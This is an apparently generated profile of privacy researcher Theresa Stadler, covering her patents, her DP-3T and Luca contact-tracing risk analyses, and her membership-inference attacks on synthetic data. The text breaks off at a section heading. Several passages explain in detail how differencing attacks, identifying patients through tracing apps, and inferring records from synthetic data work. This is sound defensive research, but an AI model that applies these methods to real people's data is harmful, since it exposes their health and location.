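# Theresa Stadler: career and research on the limits of privacy technology

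## Education, jobs and present role

Theresa Stadler is a privacy researcher in Lausanne, Switzerland. She works on privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which aim to let organisations use data while limiting what anyone learns about the individuals in it. In most of her published work, she examines whether these technologies can do what their promoters promise. During the Covid-19 pandemic, she was part of the group that designed DP-3T, a protocol for phone apps that warn people who have been near someone infected. She was also first author of a critical analysis of Luca, a German app for recording visits to venues. Her later work includes experiments in 2022 on synthetic data (artificial records drawn from a model fitted to real ones) and a theorem in 2024 about what a machine-learning system reveals when it converts an input, such as a photograph, into a set of numbers. Nearly all of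 this work is joint. In February 2026, she became a senior data scientist at the Swiss Data Science Center (SDSC).

### Education

According to her online CV, Stadler studied biomathematics at the University of Erlangen in Germany from October 2011 to August 2014, then computational neuroscience at the University of Tübingen until August 2016. The Studienstiftung des Deutschen Volkes, a German scholarship foundation, supported her from 2011 to 2016.

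In Erlangen she also worked as a research assistant on chronic pain, measuring and modelling the sodium channels that nerve cells use to fire, according to an earlier CV (Stadler, 2024). This work led to one paper, *Erythromelalgia mutation Q875E Stabilizes the activated state of sodium channel Nav1.7* (Stadler, O'Reilly and Lampert, 2015), which studied a mutation linked to an inherited pain syndrome. A sodium channel contains a voltage sensor, a part that moves when the voltage across the cell membrane changes. The mutation most likely creates a new bond that traps this sensor in the open position, and a nerve cell with such channels fires too easily. Extra calcium or magnesium brought the channel back close to normal, which fits this explanation because both are positively charged and would weaken a bond that depends on electrical attraction. According to Uniklinik RWTH Aachen's *Voltage-sensor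 trapping as a mechanism of painful gain-of-function mutations*, researchers had until then seen this kind of trapping only with animal toxins.

In Tübingen she moved on to the eye, building statistical models of how retinal ganglion cells process what a person sees.

### Privitar and the patents

Stadler joined Privitar, a London start-up, in October 2016. Its software was meant to keep privacy at an acceptable level when companies mined customer data, patient records or bank transactions, according to *Startup of the Week* in The Innovator. Companies had a reason to pay for it because, from May 2018, European law allowed fines of up to 4% of global revenue for firms that failed to anonymise data properly. Her CVs give two titles, "Data Scientist" and "Research Scientist", for what seems to be the same job. She designed and prototyped software, did research, and consulted for public bodies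 and companies.

The traditional way to make a dataset safe to share is to sanitise it by deleting, grouping or coarsening values in the real records until nobody stands out. A slide from Privitar shows four patients in their thirties with London postcodes beginning N6. After sanitisation, every row lists the age as "30-39" and the postcode as "N6", but each has a different diagnosis. Someone who knows that a 36-year-old neighbour is in the table can no longer tell which row is hers. This protection is fragile, because if all four patients had the same illness, that person would learn the neighbour's diagnosis without finding her row.

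US application 18/349,223, one of two patent filings listed in Stadler's CV, covers a system for doing this kind of work on large datasets. The abstract in the European Patent Office's *Computer-implemented privacy engineering system and method* (2021) describes software that scans data for sensitive or identifying values, produces a safe copy and blocks access to the original. It can also answer questions about totals and averages without releasing any records. The resulting US patent, McFall, Cabot and colleagues (2026), *Computer-implemented privacy engineering system and method*, is dated 19 May 2026 and lists eleven inventors. Privitar first filed in this patent family in April 2016, about six months before Stadler joined, so at least part of the idea predates her.

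A system that releases only totals and averages, not individual records, can still be open to what privacy researchers call a differencing attack. Another Privitar slide gives two average salaries, £38,000 and £36,300. If the first covers ten people and the second covers nine of those ten, the ten earn £380,000 in total and the nine earn £326,700, so the tenth person earns £53,300. An employer who checked each average separately would probably release both, because each looks harmless on its own.

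Differential privacy is a defence against this. It is a property of the procedure that produces the published output, and the procedure usually gets it by adding random noise to every answer. Call the procedure M, and take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them contains Alice's record and the other does not. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

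Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the chance of seeing some result with Alice in the data and the chance of seeing it without her. At ε = 0.5, the ratio is at most about 1.65. A result that would turn up 10% of the time without Alice turns up between roughly 6% and 16.5% of the time with her, so anyone who sees it learns little about whether she is in the data. At ε = 5, the limit is about 148, which is so high that it hardly restricts the ratio. The definition protects only individuals, so an analyst can still learn about groups, which is normally the point of publishing statistics.

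The guarantee makes answers less accurate, especially for small groups. A common method, the Laplace mechanism, adds random noise whose average size is the largest change one person could make to the answer, divided by ε. If salaries run from zero to £100,000, one person can change the total by up to £100,000, so at ε = 0.5 the noise averages £200,000. For ten people, this throws the average salary off by about £20,000, making the figure unusable, but for ten thousand people the error is about £20.

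Someone still has to choose ε, and this is the subject of the other filing, US application 17/618,765. Cabot, Guinamard and colleagues (2022), in *Method or system for querying a sensitive dataset*, describe Lens, a Privitar product for organisations such as hospitals that want to publish statistics about private data. The user lists the statistics. Lens then turns each of them into a linear equation whose unknowns are the values belonging to individuals. In the salary example these would be

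x₁ + … + x₉ + x₁₀ = 380,000
x₁ + … + x₉ = 326,700.

The software looks for combinations of equations that isolate one unknown, as subtraction does here. It also adds equations for known relationships in the data, such as that a person's spending in each category must add up to their total, because an attacker could exploit those too. Then it adds noise, runs the attacks again, and varies ε until all or nearly all of them fail.

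The user gets a report on how the noise affects privacy and accuracy. It might show that an attacker who could previously reconstruct 90% of the records now gets 52% right, compared with 50% by guessing. It also shows how far each published figure is from the true one. The user can override the software's choice of noise. An expert who handles a request by hand may turn it down after concluding that no release would be both safe and useful. Lens could also release synthetic data instead of tables, with artificial records that reflect the chosen statistics.

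In the claims, the inventors propose setting ε to the "lowest epsilon that stops all the attacks". This looks like a slip, because a lower ε means more noise, so the sensible choice would be the highest ε at which the attacks still fail. More seriously, as the inventors themselves point out, testing against a list of attacks risks fitting the defences to that list. The differential privacy bound holds against every attack, listed or not, but if the tests lead the user to a large ε, the bound is loose and the protection depends in practice on how good the list was.

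The Lens application lists nine inventors. Privitar first filed it in Britain in June 2019, two months before Stadler left the company. Patents don't specify what each inventor contributed, so it is unclear which parts of either system were hers.

In *Why are organisations slow to adopt PETs?*, a talk at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, Stadler (2018) imagined a client asking a privacy expert how strong the protection is and whether the data will still be useful. The expert answers that ε is 0.5 and the average distortion is 3.27, and the client does not know what to make of either figure. Stadler argued that businesses could not tell what the law required of them, which technique suited which purpose, or what they would gain in return for less accurate figures. Textbook differential privacy also fell short of their needs. It handled a single release of simple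 statistics well enough, but companies wanted to publish repeatedly from several linked tables with high accuracy.

Her main example was a phone company that wants to publish how many people pass through each part of London, and suppresses small counts to protect individuals. Suppose the count for one area is 75 between 08:00 and 10:22, and 76 between 08:00 and 10:24. An attacker who can tie the extra person to Alice knows where she was at 10:23. Suppression doesn't prevent this because neither count is small. Adding noise would help, but she showed that it also makes the counts less accurate. As the noise increased, a count of 111 became 108, 97 or 83, and a count of 608 became 605, 594 or 580. The largest error was 28 people in both cases, which is about a quarter of the smaller count and under 5% of the larger.

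She ended with a list of work for researchers, including better measures of disclosure risk, task-specific measures of usefulness, and demonstrations that theoretical attacks succeed in practice. Much of her later research covers topics on this list.

Stadler left Privitar in August 2019. Investors valued the company at $400 million the following year, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Informatica, a data-management company, announced in August 2023 that it had completed its purchase of Privitar (Informatica, 2023).

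### EPFL and the thesis

In November 2019 Stadler returned to EPFL as a doctoral student in SPRING, a security and privacy laboratory led by her supervisor, Carmela Troncoso. EPFL's directory entry *Carmela Troncoso* still listed Troncoso at SPRING in September 2026. Troncoso is also Stadler's most frequent co-author. Stadler's list of *publications* also includes work with Bristena Oprisanu on synthetic data, with Wouter Lueks and Katharina Kohls on Luca, and with Bogdan Kulynych, Nicolas Papernot and Michael Gastpar on the 2024 theorem. Kulynych was also Troncoso's doctoral student at EPFL.

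Stadler says on her website that her research aims to find a definition of privacy that captures what people mean by the word and is still precise enough for engineers to build to and check. She described a similar problem in her 2018 talk, where ε was precise but the client could not interpret it. However, she seems to have become more critical of the available tools. She says that at Privitar she worked with organisations in many industries to find general-purpose technologies for using data safely, but in 2022 she and Troncoso published an article called "Why the search for a privacy-preserving data sharing mechanism is failing".

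She defended her thesis in public on 1 November 2024, the date in Stadler's post *On the Fundamental Limits of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. The target of Stadler (2024), in *On the fundamental limits of privacy-enhancing technologies*, is the suggestion that PETs can reduce privacy risks at little or no cost to the usefulness of the data or the system. She takes three cases:

- High-quality synthetic data still leaks sensitive information about individuals in the original records, and strong privacy guarantees make the artificial records much less useful.
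- A machine-learning representation, the set of numbers into which a model converts an input, cannot be highly useful for its intended task and also prevent every inference beyond the answer to that task.
- Some risks of proximity-tracing apps come with their basic function, so no choice of design removes them.

These results differ in strength. The result about representations is a theorem, so it holds for any method that meets its assumptions. The claim in the thesis abstract that good synthetic data "inevitably" leaks rests mainly on experiments, which cannot by themselves rule out a better generator. The argument about tracing apps is an analysis of designs. It is most convincing where the risk follows directly from the app's purpose, since an app that warns people about an infected contact must reveal something about that contact.

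EPFL nominated Stadler's thesis work for its doctorate award in 2024, and its computer science school gave her a teaching assistant award in 2021. She lists several reviewing roles in her 2025 CV. She was on the programme committee of the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium, a conference in her field, from 2019 to 2024 and again for 2026. Her other programme committееs were for FAccT 2024, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and AsiaCCS 2026, a security conference. She also reviewed a 2022 Ada Lovelace Institute report on data regulation and Troncoso's chapter on privacy and online rights for the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, a reference work.

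From January 2025 she stayed on at EPFL as a postdoctoral researcher and lecturer. She taught information security and privacy to bachelor's and master's students and continued to work on synthetic data, differential privacy and privacy-preserving machine learning.

### The present role

The SDSC is a partnership between EPFL and ETH Zurich, according to the Swiss Data Science Center's *Privacy Policy*. Stadler joined its Innovation team in Lausanne as a Senior Data Scientist in February 2026, according to her profile, the Swiss Data Science Center's *Theresa Stadler*. The profile is labelled "(Alumni)", but this probably doesn't mean she has left, because the same label appears on the profile of a colleague who started in the same month, the Swiss Data Science Center's *Thomas Stegmüller*. EPFL's staff directory entry, *Theresa Stadler*, still listed her at the SDSC in August 2026.

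## Risk analyses of contact-tracing systems

The Covid-19 pandemic reached Europe a few months after Stadler began her doctorate. Health officials trace infections by asking patients who they have met, but interviews require many trained staff, and patients can't name the strangers who sat near them on a bus. To address these problems, DP-3T traced who had been near a patient (proximity tracing), and Luca traced who had been at the same venue (presence tracing). Stadler and her co-authors based both analyses mainly on the systems' designs, asking what information the parties could each see and how they could use it.

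### How DP-3T works

Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, describe three versions of the protocol. The simplest has five steps:

1. Each phone picks a random secret key. Every day it replaces the key with a hash of the old one, SKₜ = H(SKₜ₋₁). A hash is a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse.
2. From the day's key, the phone computes a set of identifiers and broadcasts them over Bluetooth in random order. If each lasts 15 minutes, it needs 96 a day. Without the key, nobody can tell that they come from the same phone.
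3. Phones nearby store the identifiers they hear, with the day and the signal strength, which gives a rough idea of distance. They delete these records after 14 days.
4. A user who tests positive can upload her key for the first day on which she was contagious, once the health authority has authorised it. Her phone then starts again with a new random key.
5. All other phones download the uploaded keys, recompute the identifiers and look for matches. If the matches add up to a long, close contact, the phone warns its owner.

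Anyone with the uploaded key can derive that day's identifiers and later ones, but not earlier ones, because the hash cannot be reversed. Phones do the matching, so the server's operator never sees who met whom.

The weak point is that anyone can work out which identifiers belong to the same patient. A user could modify her app to log exact times and find that she was near the same patient at 10:11 and at 14:14. If she saw ten people the first time and eight the second, and only one person was there both times, that person is the patient.

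In another version, every identifier has its own random seed, which removes this link. Phones download a compressed list and can check their own records against it, but can't extract its entries. Patients can also leave out periods they want to keep private, such as a Friday night. This version takes 2,880 bytes per patient instead of 36. At Germany's peak of 6,294 new cases a day, each phone would have had to download about 17 MB daily instead of 0.2 MB. The remaining version is a compromise that uses a new seed every few hours.

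Stadler is one of 34 people named on the paper. She says she helped develop the protocol, and she counts the project's separate evaluation of privacy and security risks among her own research. The evaluation appeared under the project's name, so it is unclear who wrote which part.

### The argument over a central server

In the main alternative to DP-3T, a central server does the matching. It issues the identifiers and records which user each one belongs to. When someone tests positive, her phone uploads the identifiers it has received from other phones, and the server looks up the users they belong to. Depending on the system, the server then alerts those users or waits for their phones to query it.

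Troncoso and colleagues objected that the operator of a central server could map people's contacts. Every patient who reports adds a list of encounters, including those with people who never test positive, and the lists soon overlap. The operator could also recognise identifiers that someone had recorded in the street, and so follow people's movements. False alerts would also be easier to cause, since in most central designs an infected user could add a stranger's identifiers to her list before uploading it. The worry about misuse was reasonable, since Singapore, which had a central system, later gave its police access to the data.

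The central design hides from users when, and how often, they were near a patient, an advantage that DP-3T's designers acknowledged. In DP-3T the patients' keys are public, so a user with a modified app can find this out. Vaudenay (2020), a cryptographer at EPFL, emphasized this weakness in *Analysis of DP3T*, days after DP-3T's first version came out. The paper warned that people could identify patients who reported their infection, and that some of DP-3T's protections might have the opposite of their intended effect. Central records can also help epidemiologists see where outbreaks start, a purpose that DP-3T's designers deliberately left out.

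The choice between centralised and decentralised contact tracing depends partly on which attacker is the greater concern. A curious neighbour can spy only on people who come near, while the operator of a central server can watch a large part of the population at once. DP-3T, which is decentralised, therefore seems the better design, although neighbours may still be able to identify a patient in a small village.

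Apple and Google did much to settle the choice between centralised and decentralised contact tracing by building a decentralised system into their phones. The DP-3T project describes their specification as "very similar" to its own simplest version. Unlike that version, the Apple and Google system has phones pick a new random key every day, so outsiders can link a patient's identifiers within a day but not across days. Troncoso and colleagues had recommended shorter periods of two to four hours. Other groups published similar protocols at about the same time, so DP-3T doesn't deserve all the credit. Members of the project helped to deploy apps in Switzerland, Germany, Portugal, Belgium and Estonia, and more than 40 apps eventually used the Apple and Google system.

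### Risks that no design removes

Suppose Anna works from home and has met nobody in the past two weeks except her neighbour Ben. If her phone warns her of an exposure, she knows that Ben has tested positive. Encryption can't prevent this, because Anna uses only the alert and her own memory. The app could protect Ben's privacy only by not warning her. If she had met one person each day instead, she would also need to know the day of the contact to identify who had tested positive. The basic alert doesn't include the day, but in DP-3T's simplest version a technically skilled user could recover it from the data on her phone.

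People who meet many others can get around this by registering many accounts and using each for an hour. If only the account used at three o'clock receives an alert, the patient was among the people nearby at that time. This also works against systems that use a central server.

Troncoso and colleagues thought the danger was greatest for people who share a routine, such as passengers on the same daily bus. Friends and family will usually hear about the infection anyway, and people can't name a stranger they saw only once.

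Design can remove or reduce other risks. Someone watching the network might see a phone upload its key and conclude that its owner is infected, so in DP-3T all phones also send dummy uploads. An attacker might record identifiers near a hospital and replay them elsewhere to cause false alerts, so phones accept each identifier only on the day, or during the shorter period, when it is valid. A powerful antenna can still make a distant phone seem close, and a jammer can stop Bluetooth from working.

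Stadler returns to this distinction in the contact-tracing part of her thesis and argues that designers should look for such built-in risks at the earliest stage. This is sensible because a government that finds one later can only accept it or withdraw the system.

### Did the Swiss app work?

Switzerland ran the SwissCovid app from 25 June 2020 to 1 April 2022. The app had around 1.9 million users, about 26% of residents aged 16 and over, according to *Interplay of Digital Proximity App Use and SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine Uptake in Switzerland*.

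Stadler and 19 co-authors wrote the first study of the Swiss contact-tracing app's effectiveness, *Early evidence of effectiveness of digital contact tracing for SARS-CoV-2 in Switzerland* (Salathé, Althaus and colleagues, 2020). The study combined several independent sources of Swiss data instead of running a trial. It found that the app reached people who had been exposed, some of whom then tested positive. This showed that the whole process could work, from an infected user's upload to a newly discovered case. The study did not estimate how many infections the app prevented, and several of its authors had designed the app's protocol.

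A Johns Hopkins review of the same title put early uptake at about 20% of the population and noted that a lot of data was missing. It also identified the decentralised design as an obstacle to measuring the app's effect. Nobody held a list of the people the app had warned, which protected privacy but made it harder to show that the app was useful.

In *SwissCovid in the Perspective of Its Goals*, Vaudenay and Vuagnoux reviewed the SwissCovid app after a year and called its performance "rather poor". At the peak, about 22% of the population actively used it. They estimated that the app may have discovered about 1% of cases while causing 5% of quarantines, and that far fewer than 2% of its alerts were useful.

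These findings are compatible, because an alert requires both people to use the app. If 22% of people use it and they mix at random with everyone else, it covers only 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5%, of encounters. The share falls further when patients don't upload their keys. However, among contacts outside the patient's household, those who received an app alert went into quarantine about a day earlier on average than those who didn't. The alert may not fully explain this difference, since people who install a tracing app are probably more careful.

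Some of the problems with contact-tracing systems were unrelated to cryptography. A 2022 retrospective by DP-3T members, published in *Communications of the ACM* and listed among Stadler's publications, reports that the least reliable steps in most countries were getting an upload code to the patient and reaching the health service after an alert. Both steps usually depended on staff, and delays there cancelled out the time saved by the phones.

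### The Luca analysis

In early 2021, German states wanted to reopen restaurants and resume events, and needed something better than paper visitor lists. The Luca app, made by the Berlin company neXenio, offered a check-in function before the government's Corona-Warn-App did, according to researchers interviewed by CISPA, a German centre for information security. Luca also collected visitors' contact details, as many states required.

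*Preliminary Analysis of Potential Harms in the Luca Tracing System* (Stadler, Lueks and colleagues, 2021) is based on Luca's published security documents, because the source code was not yet open. A new user gave a name, address and phone number, which the app encrypted and stored on Luca's server under a permanent user number. For each visit, the app displayed a QR code containing a new visit number and an encrypted reference to the user. The venue scanned the code, added a second layer of encryption and sent the record to the server with the time and the scanner's number. When the user left, the phone reported the departure time.

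If a visitor later tested positive, she could release her data to the health department, which then sent the server the keys to her visit numbers. The server used them to find the venues she had been to. Each venue removed its layer of encryption from the records for the relevant hours, and the health department removed the remaining layer. Officials could then call the other guests.

The double encryption hid names, but Luca's operator could still see in real time how many people were at each venue and when they came and went. People who arrived and left together probably knew each other. Phones also contacted the server directly to confirm each check-in, which exposed their internet addresses. If someone checked in at a mosque at one o'clock and a café at three, the two visit numbers would be unrelated, but a matching internet address and phone model would probably mean that the same person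 made both visits.

Luca's developers had argued that IP addresses couldn't be used to tell users apart because mobile networks let many customers share an address. In a small test, the researchers had a phone contact their own server. The phone's address stayed the same until it disconnected from the network. Connection numbers known as ports also rose in sequence, which could help tell apart people who shared an address. Some networks gave each phone a unique address of the newer IPv6 type. The researchers said these results needed confirmation on a larger scale.

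Patients were even more exposed, because once a patient released her data, the operator could see every venue she had visited, with exact times, under her permanent user number. The operator might also have her home IP address, since she had probably sent the data while quarantining at home.

From this the authors derived harms to different groups:

- Someone could track individual visitors, or threaten to reveal a public figure's infection or attendance at an event.
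- Political and religious groups would leave a central record of meetings that might otherwise not appear in any database.
- Anyone with access could rank venues by infections, and the stigma could spread to the communities that used them.

All of this was possible while the system worked normally. An operator who was dishonest, hacked or under legal pressure could also decrypt visitors' identities. Luca's documents list six security objectives, and Stadler and her co-authors concluded that each either depended on trusting the operator or was not met.

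Some flaws could be fixed. For example, certificates from a trusted third party would make it harder for the operator to pose as a health department. Other flaws were inherent in the system's design. All of Germany's 400-plus health departments had access to the same daily master key, so a leak from any one of them could expose the records. The operator also supplied the web software that venues and health departments used to decrypt data, and could secretly alter it for a single target. Opening the source code would not prevent this, because the operator could still run different code.

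### Luca's reply and what happened next

The developers responded within days, pointing out that the researchers had built a decentralised alternative, CrowdNotifier (luca, 2021). The developers also said that their server held no test results, and that nobody could decrypt the data alone. They added that almost any app exposes internet addresses and that misusing them is illegal. That is true, but the researchers' complaint was that users had no protection except trust in the operator. The developers accepted several points and promised certificates from a subsidiary of the federal printing company, user numbers that change, and a system in which health departments would compute patients' visit numbers themselves.

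luca's developers also argued that decentralised apps reached too few people. Of about 2.6 million people infected in Germany, only 302,000 (under 12%) had used the Corona-Warn-App to warn others. The developers counted each of these users as a broken chain of infection, which is too generous to the app because a warning helps only if someone receives it and acts on it.

Luca's developers addressed access by other state bodies by saying that Luca was voluntary and that the authorities would have to collect keys from every place that held them. The claim that it was voluntary was already doubtful, because Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania's rules required electronic visitor records "by means of the LUCA app", as quoted in the *Joint Statement on Digital Contact Tracing* published by HGI, a security institute in Bochum. Stadler wrote in *Analysis of the Potential Harms in the LUCA Tracing System*,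 a post on her website, that some states had made Luca compulsory for venues including churches, therapists and party meetings.

Stadler discussed the analysis in interviews with the main evening news programmes of Germany's two national public broadcasters, ARD and ZDF, and Eva Wolfangel covered the findings in *Die Zeit*. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, cited the analysis when it called for an end to Luca.

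In May 2021 the security expert Marcus Mengs showed that an attacker could hide malicious code in the data that health departments opened in Excel, and possibly paralyse a department, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Vulnerability in contact tracing app Luca*. The federal cybersecurity office thought the attack plausible but found no evidence that anyone had used it. Stadler and colleagues had not predicted this flaw. They could hardly have found it in design documents, because it lay in how the software handled its input.

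They had, however, named law enforcement among those who might want the data. In late 2021 a man died after falling as he left a restaurant in Mainz, and police wanted witnesses. The local health department obtained the guests' Luca data as if there had been an infection, and police contacted 21 people. Prosecutors later admitted that this had no legal basis. The police got the data through one health department and one restaurant, without breaking any encryption or pressuring Luca's operator. The keys spread across Germany were therefore much less of an obstacle than the developers had suggested.

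The Mainz case confirms the prediction that police would want the data, but it doesn't show how often this happened. No case of the operator tracking visitors or ranking venues seems to have come to light. That is weak evidence that it never happened, since, according to the risk analysis, the operator could do much of this without anyone noticing.

By then Luca had also lost its early advantage, because the Corona-Warn-App had added check-ins. Saxony had decided early on that the official app was enough. During 2022 the states let their contracts with Luca run out, and its developers turned it into an app for paying in restaurants.

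## Experiments on synthetic data and the policy papers that followed

While working on contact tracing, Stadler also tested synthetic data, which companies and public bodies were promoting as a safe way to publish sensitive records. NHS England had advertised "absolute privacy", according to Stadler's research page, *Design of Evaluation Frameworks*. Proponents usually argued that no artificial record belongs to a real person, so an attacker has nobody to identify.

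In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2020), Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso tested the privacy of synthetic data by attacking it. They concluded that synthetic data either fails to stop attacks or loses much of its usefulness, and that it offers no better trade-off than traditional sanitisation of the real records. The peer-reviewed version appeared at USENIX Security in 2022.

Many developers had tested privacy by measuring how closely the artificial records resembled real ones. This test catches a generator that copies someone's record, but it can miss subtler leaks. For example, one patient with an enormous hospital bill might raise the average bill in the artificial data even if no artificial record resembles hers.

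### How the attack works

The team set up a game between an attacker and a data holder, such as a hospital:

1. The attacker picks a target whose record he already knows.
2. The hospital draws 999 other patients at random. It then flips a coin to decide whether to add the target or one more random patient.
3. It fits a generator to these 1,000 real records and publishes 1,000 artificial ones.
4. The attacker studies the artificial records and guesses whether the target was among the real ones.

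Winning the game can harm the target even though the attacker already knew the target's record. If the data came from an HIV clinic, for example, the attacker would learn that the target was a patient there.

To prepare, the attacker uses the same software as the hospital and 10,000 records from the same population. He fits generators to samples of these records, with and without the target's record, and produces synthetic datasets from each. He then trains a classifier to tell the two groups of datasets apart using summary figures such as averages, counts or correlations. Adding an ordinary patient's record barely changes these figures, though adding an outlier's may change them a lot.

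The attacker's advantage is twice his probability of guessing correctly, minus one. It is 0 for someone who guesses at random and 1 for someone who is always right. With the real data he can simply look the target up, so his advantage is 1. The privacy gain from publishing synthetic data instead is therefore

privacy gain = 1 − attacker's advantage.

If an attacker guesses correctly 80% of the time, his advantage is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and the privacy gain is 0.4. At a gain of 0.8, he is still right 60% of the time.

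### Which patients remained exposed

The researchers used hospital records from Texas and the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census. In each they chose five targets at random and five outliers with rare or extreme values. They tested five generators:

- IndHist reproduces the distribution of each column separately.
- BayNet also models how columns depend on one another.
- CTGAN trains two neural networks against each other.
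- PrivBay is a differentially private version of BayNet.
- PATEGAN adds differential privacy to a system of the same general type as CTGAN.

The first three, which have no formal privacy guarantee, protected the random targets almost completely but the outliers much less, a difference that an average over the whole population would have hidden. In the Texas data, an attack using simple summary statistics left four of the five outliers with average gains below 0.8 under all three generators. One had a gain below 0.005 under CTGAN, so the attacker was almost always right about that patient.

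It was also hard to predict who would be exposed. When the attacker of the Adult data switched from simple summaries to correlations, the lowest gain under IndHist fell from 0.64 to below 0.32, even though IndHist ignores relationships between columns. A different person also became the most exposed, so a data holder who had tested only the first attack would have misidentified who was most at risk.

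For comparison, the team sanitised the Texas records with a procedure based on one from NHS England. The procedure grouped categories, capped extreme numbers, deleted rows with rare values and made sure at least ten people shared each combination of certain demographic details. It protected two of the five outliers well, with gains of at least 0.8, probably because it tended to delete their rows. The other three had gains of 0.3 or less under at least one attack.

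BayNet protected those three outliers better than sanitisation did. The simple-summary attack had almost completely broken their protection under sanitisation, but their gains with BayNet were at least 0.48. With PrivBay, one outlier's lowest gain under the three attacks was 0.77 at ε = 10 and 0.97 at the stricter ε = 1. BayNet protected a different outlier less well than sanitisation did, with a gain of 0.62 instead of 1.0.

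Synthetic data also did well in some tests of attribute inference, where the attacker knows most of a record and tries to deduce the rest. It almost completely protected the length of hospital stay for all five outliers, while sanitisation gave three of them a privacy gain of 0.2 or less. Neither method helped much with race. At least for the outlier that the team examined in detail, this was because the real data had given the attacker little advantage to begin with, so a low gain isn't always a sign of danger.

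### A leak in the differentially private tools

The most surprising result came from PrivBay and PATEGAN at ε = 0.1, a very strict setting. The guarantee limits the attacker's advantage to e^ε − 1, or about 0.105, so every patient should have had a gain above 0.89, but two of the five Texas outliers had gains below 0.1.

The mathematics was sound, but the available software didn't follow it. Both tools need the range of each numerical column and the possible values of each categorical one. To save users from entering these, the programmers had the software read them from the real data, a step the privacy guarantee didn't cover. Suppose one patient's bill is $2 million and nobody else's exceeds $500,000. The artificial bills can run up to $2 million if her record is in the data but stop at $500,000 if it isn't, so an attacker can check for her record by looking at the largest artificial bill.

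Stadler and colleagues changed both programs so that the user supplies this information separately. Most outliers then had the protection the guarantee required. A few still had less, and the team could not fully explain why.

This finding is useful regardless of one's view of synthetic data, because a hospital that had bought such a tool would have exposed a patient despite having a valid proof. The fix is harder to apply elsewhere, though. The researchers could estimate the ranges for Texas from another year's records, but a hospital with a unique dataset may have no comparable records.

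### The cost in accuracy

The team then trained models to predict a patient's risk of dying, in five categories, and tested them on real patients from the following year. With 1,000 training records, the average accuracy was:

| Training data | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Real records | 72.2% |
| Sanitised records | 70.5% |
| BayNet | 68.0% |
| PrivBay, ε = 10 | 62.0% |

BayNet scored 2.5 points lower than sanitisation, a loss some hospitals might accept because it protected several outliers better. PrivBay scored much lower, but it improved quickly with more data. At 5,000 records, PrivBay reached 68.4% and BayNet 68.9%, against 74.2% for the real records. The additional loss from differential privacy had fallen from 6 points to half a point, and nearly all the remaining loss came from the generator. That fall makes sense because hiding one person requires less distortion in a larger dataset.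 Many hospital datasets have far more than 5,000 records, so the figures for 1,000 probably overstate the loss.

Simple averages came out much worse. The mean charge for accommodation was between $9,000 and $11,000 in the real data, but between $218,000 and $232,000 in BayNet's. BayNet sorted each column into 25 bins, which probably caused the error. If the range ran up to about $11 million, each bin would be $440,000 wide. Nearly every patient would fall into the lowest bin, and amounts drawn at random from it would average $220,000. If this explanation is right, the problem is with this tool rather than with synthetic data in general. Narrower bins for ordinary bills might have prevented the error without anyone looking at the patients' data.

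When the researchers instead set the ranges from the real records, BayNet's average error fell from $215,000 to $9,000, which is still nearly as large as the true figure. But doing this brought back the leak they had just fixed, and three of the five outliers had gains of 0.35 or less, even with differential privacy.

They also tested whether synthetic data preserves useful information about outliers, since vendors recommended it for detecting fraud and rare medical problems. Including one outlier's record raised the chance of a correct prediction for a similar patient by 19 percentage points. Sanitisation preserved this benefit but left the outlier exposed, with a privacy gain below 0.3. PrivBay at ε = 1 raised the privacy gain to at least 0.77 but reduced the benefit to 2 percentage points.

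This is the paper's best evidence for an unavoidable trade-off, because the attacker and the analyst both relied on the influence of a single record. However, with 1,000 records, adding an outlier to the real data lowered the chance of a correct prediction by at least 30 percentage points for four of the five test patients. Suppressing outliers can therefore also remove misleading signals.

### How well the conclusion holds up

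The experiments found several exposed patients, and even one is enough to refute a promise of absolute privacy. The results don't show how many people are at risk, since the team tested only ten targets in each dataset and picked half of them for being unusual. The team also assumed a well-informed attacker, who had the target's full record and ten times as many records as the hospital used. But the attack was fairly simple, so a better one might succeed against patients who looked safe.

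The broader claim, that synthetic data offers no better trade-off than sanitisation, is less well supported. BayNet protected some outliers much better with a modest loss of accuracy, and whether that is a better trade-off depends on what the data is for. The paper's stronger point is that sanitisation is more predictable, since a hospital knows what it removes when it deletes a row but can't easily tell what information a generator has kept.

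All five generators are also several years old. A newer one might imitate the real data more faithfully, which would make it more useful but could also reveal more to an attacker. *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics* (Turner, Stoel and de Wolf, 2026), a paper for the Dutch statistics office, still describes usefulness, disclosure risk and evaluation as serious challenges. It also notes that people now use synthetic data for other purposes, such as testing algorithms. A programmer who only wants to know whether a system crashes doesn't need accurate averages, so the trade-off between usefulness and privacy matters much less there.

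Some vendors have become more careful. In 2020 Hazy, which sells synthetic data, claimed in a passage quoted by Stadler and her co-authors that its product "carries through all of the statistical properties, patterns and correlations" of the original. In *What makes synthetic data privacy-preserving?* (2023), Hazy acknowledged that some synthetic data lets people reconstruct the original records, and recommended combining it with another privacy technology. Statistical agencies have done this at scale. In *Synthetic Data, Similarity-based Privacy Metrics, and Regulatory (Non-)Compliance* (2024), Ganev listed differentially private releases of census data in the United States and Britain and a similar release in Israel, but noted that many research papers still proposed generators without this protection.

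The most important challenge to the pessimistic view comes from Bogdan Kulynych, Stadler's co-author on the 2024 theorem, and Jean Louis Raisaro, both at Lausanne University Hospital. Data holders often need an ε of 5 to 10 to get useful results, and by the standard formulas an attacker could then succeed up to 99% of the time. According to SYNTHIA's *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, a June 2026 interview, this is largely a fault of the formulas. In one setting where the usual method gave 99%, Kulynych and Raisaro's more precise calculation, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, gave a maximum of 26%.

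The 2020 experiments are consistent with this. The formula that Stadler's team used, e^ε − 1, gives 1.72 at ε = 1, which sets no limit because the advantage can't exceed 1. Yet at that setting all five Texas outliers were well protected against the team's attacks, as long as the ranges didn't come from the real records. A hospital may therefore be able to use a larger ε, and get more accurate data, while still proving that the risk is acceptable. That would help most with totals, averages and common patterns. The data would still be unsuitable for analyzing outliers, because differential privacy limits the influence of any single record.

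### The argument to policymakers

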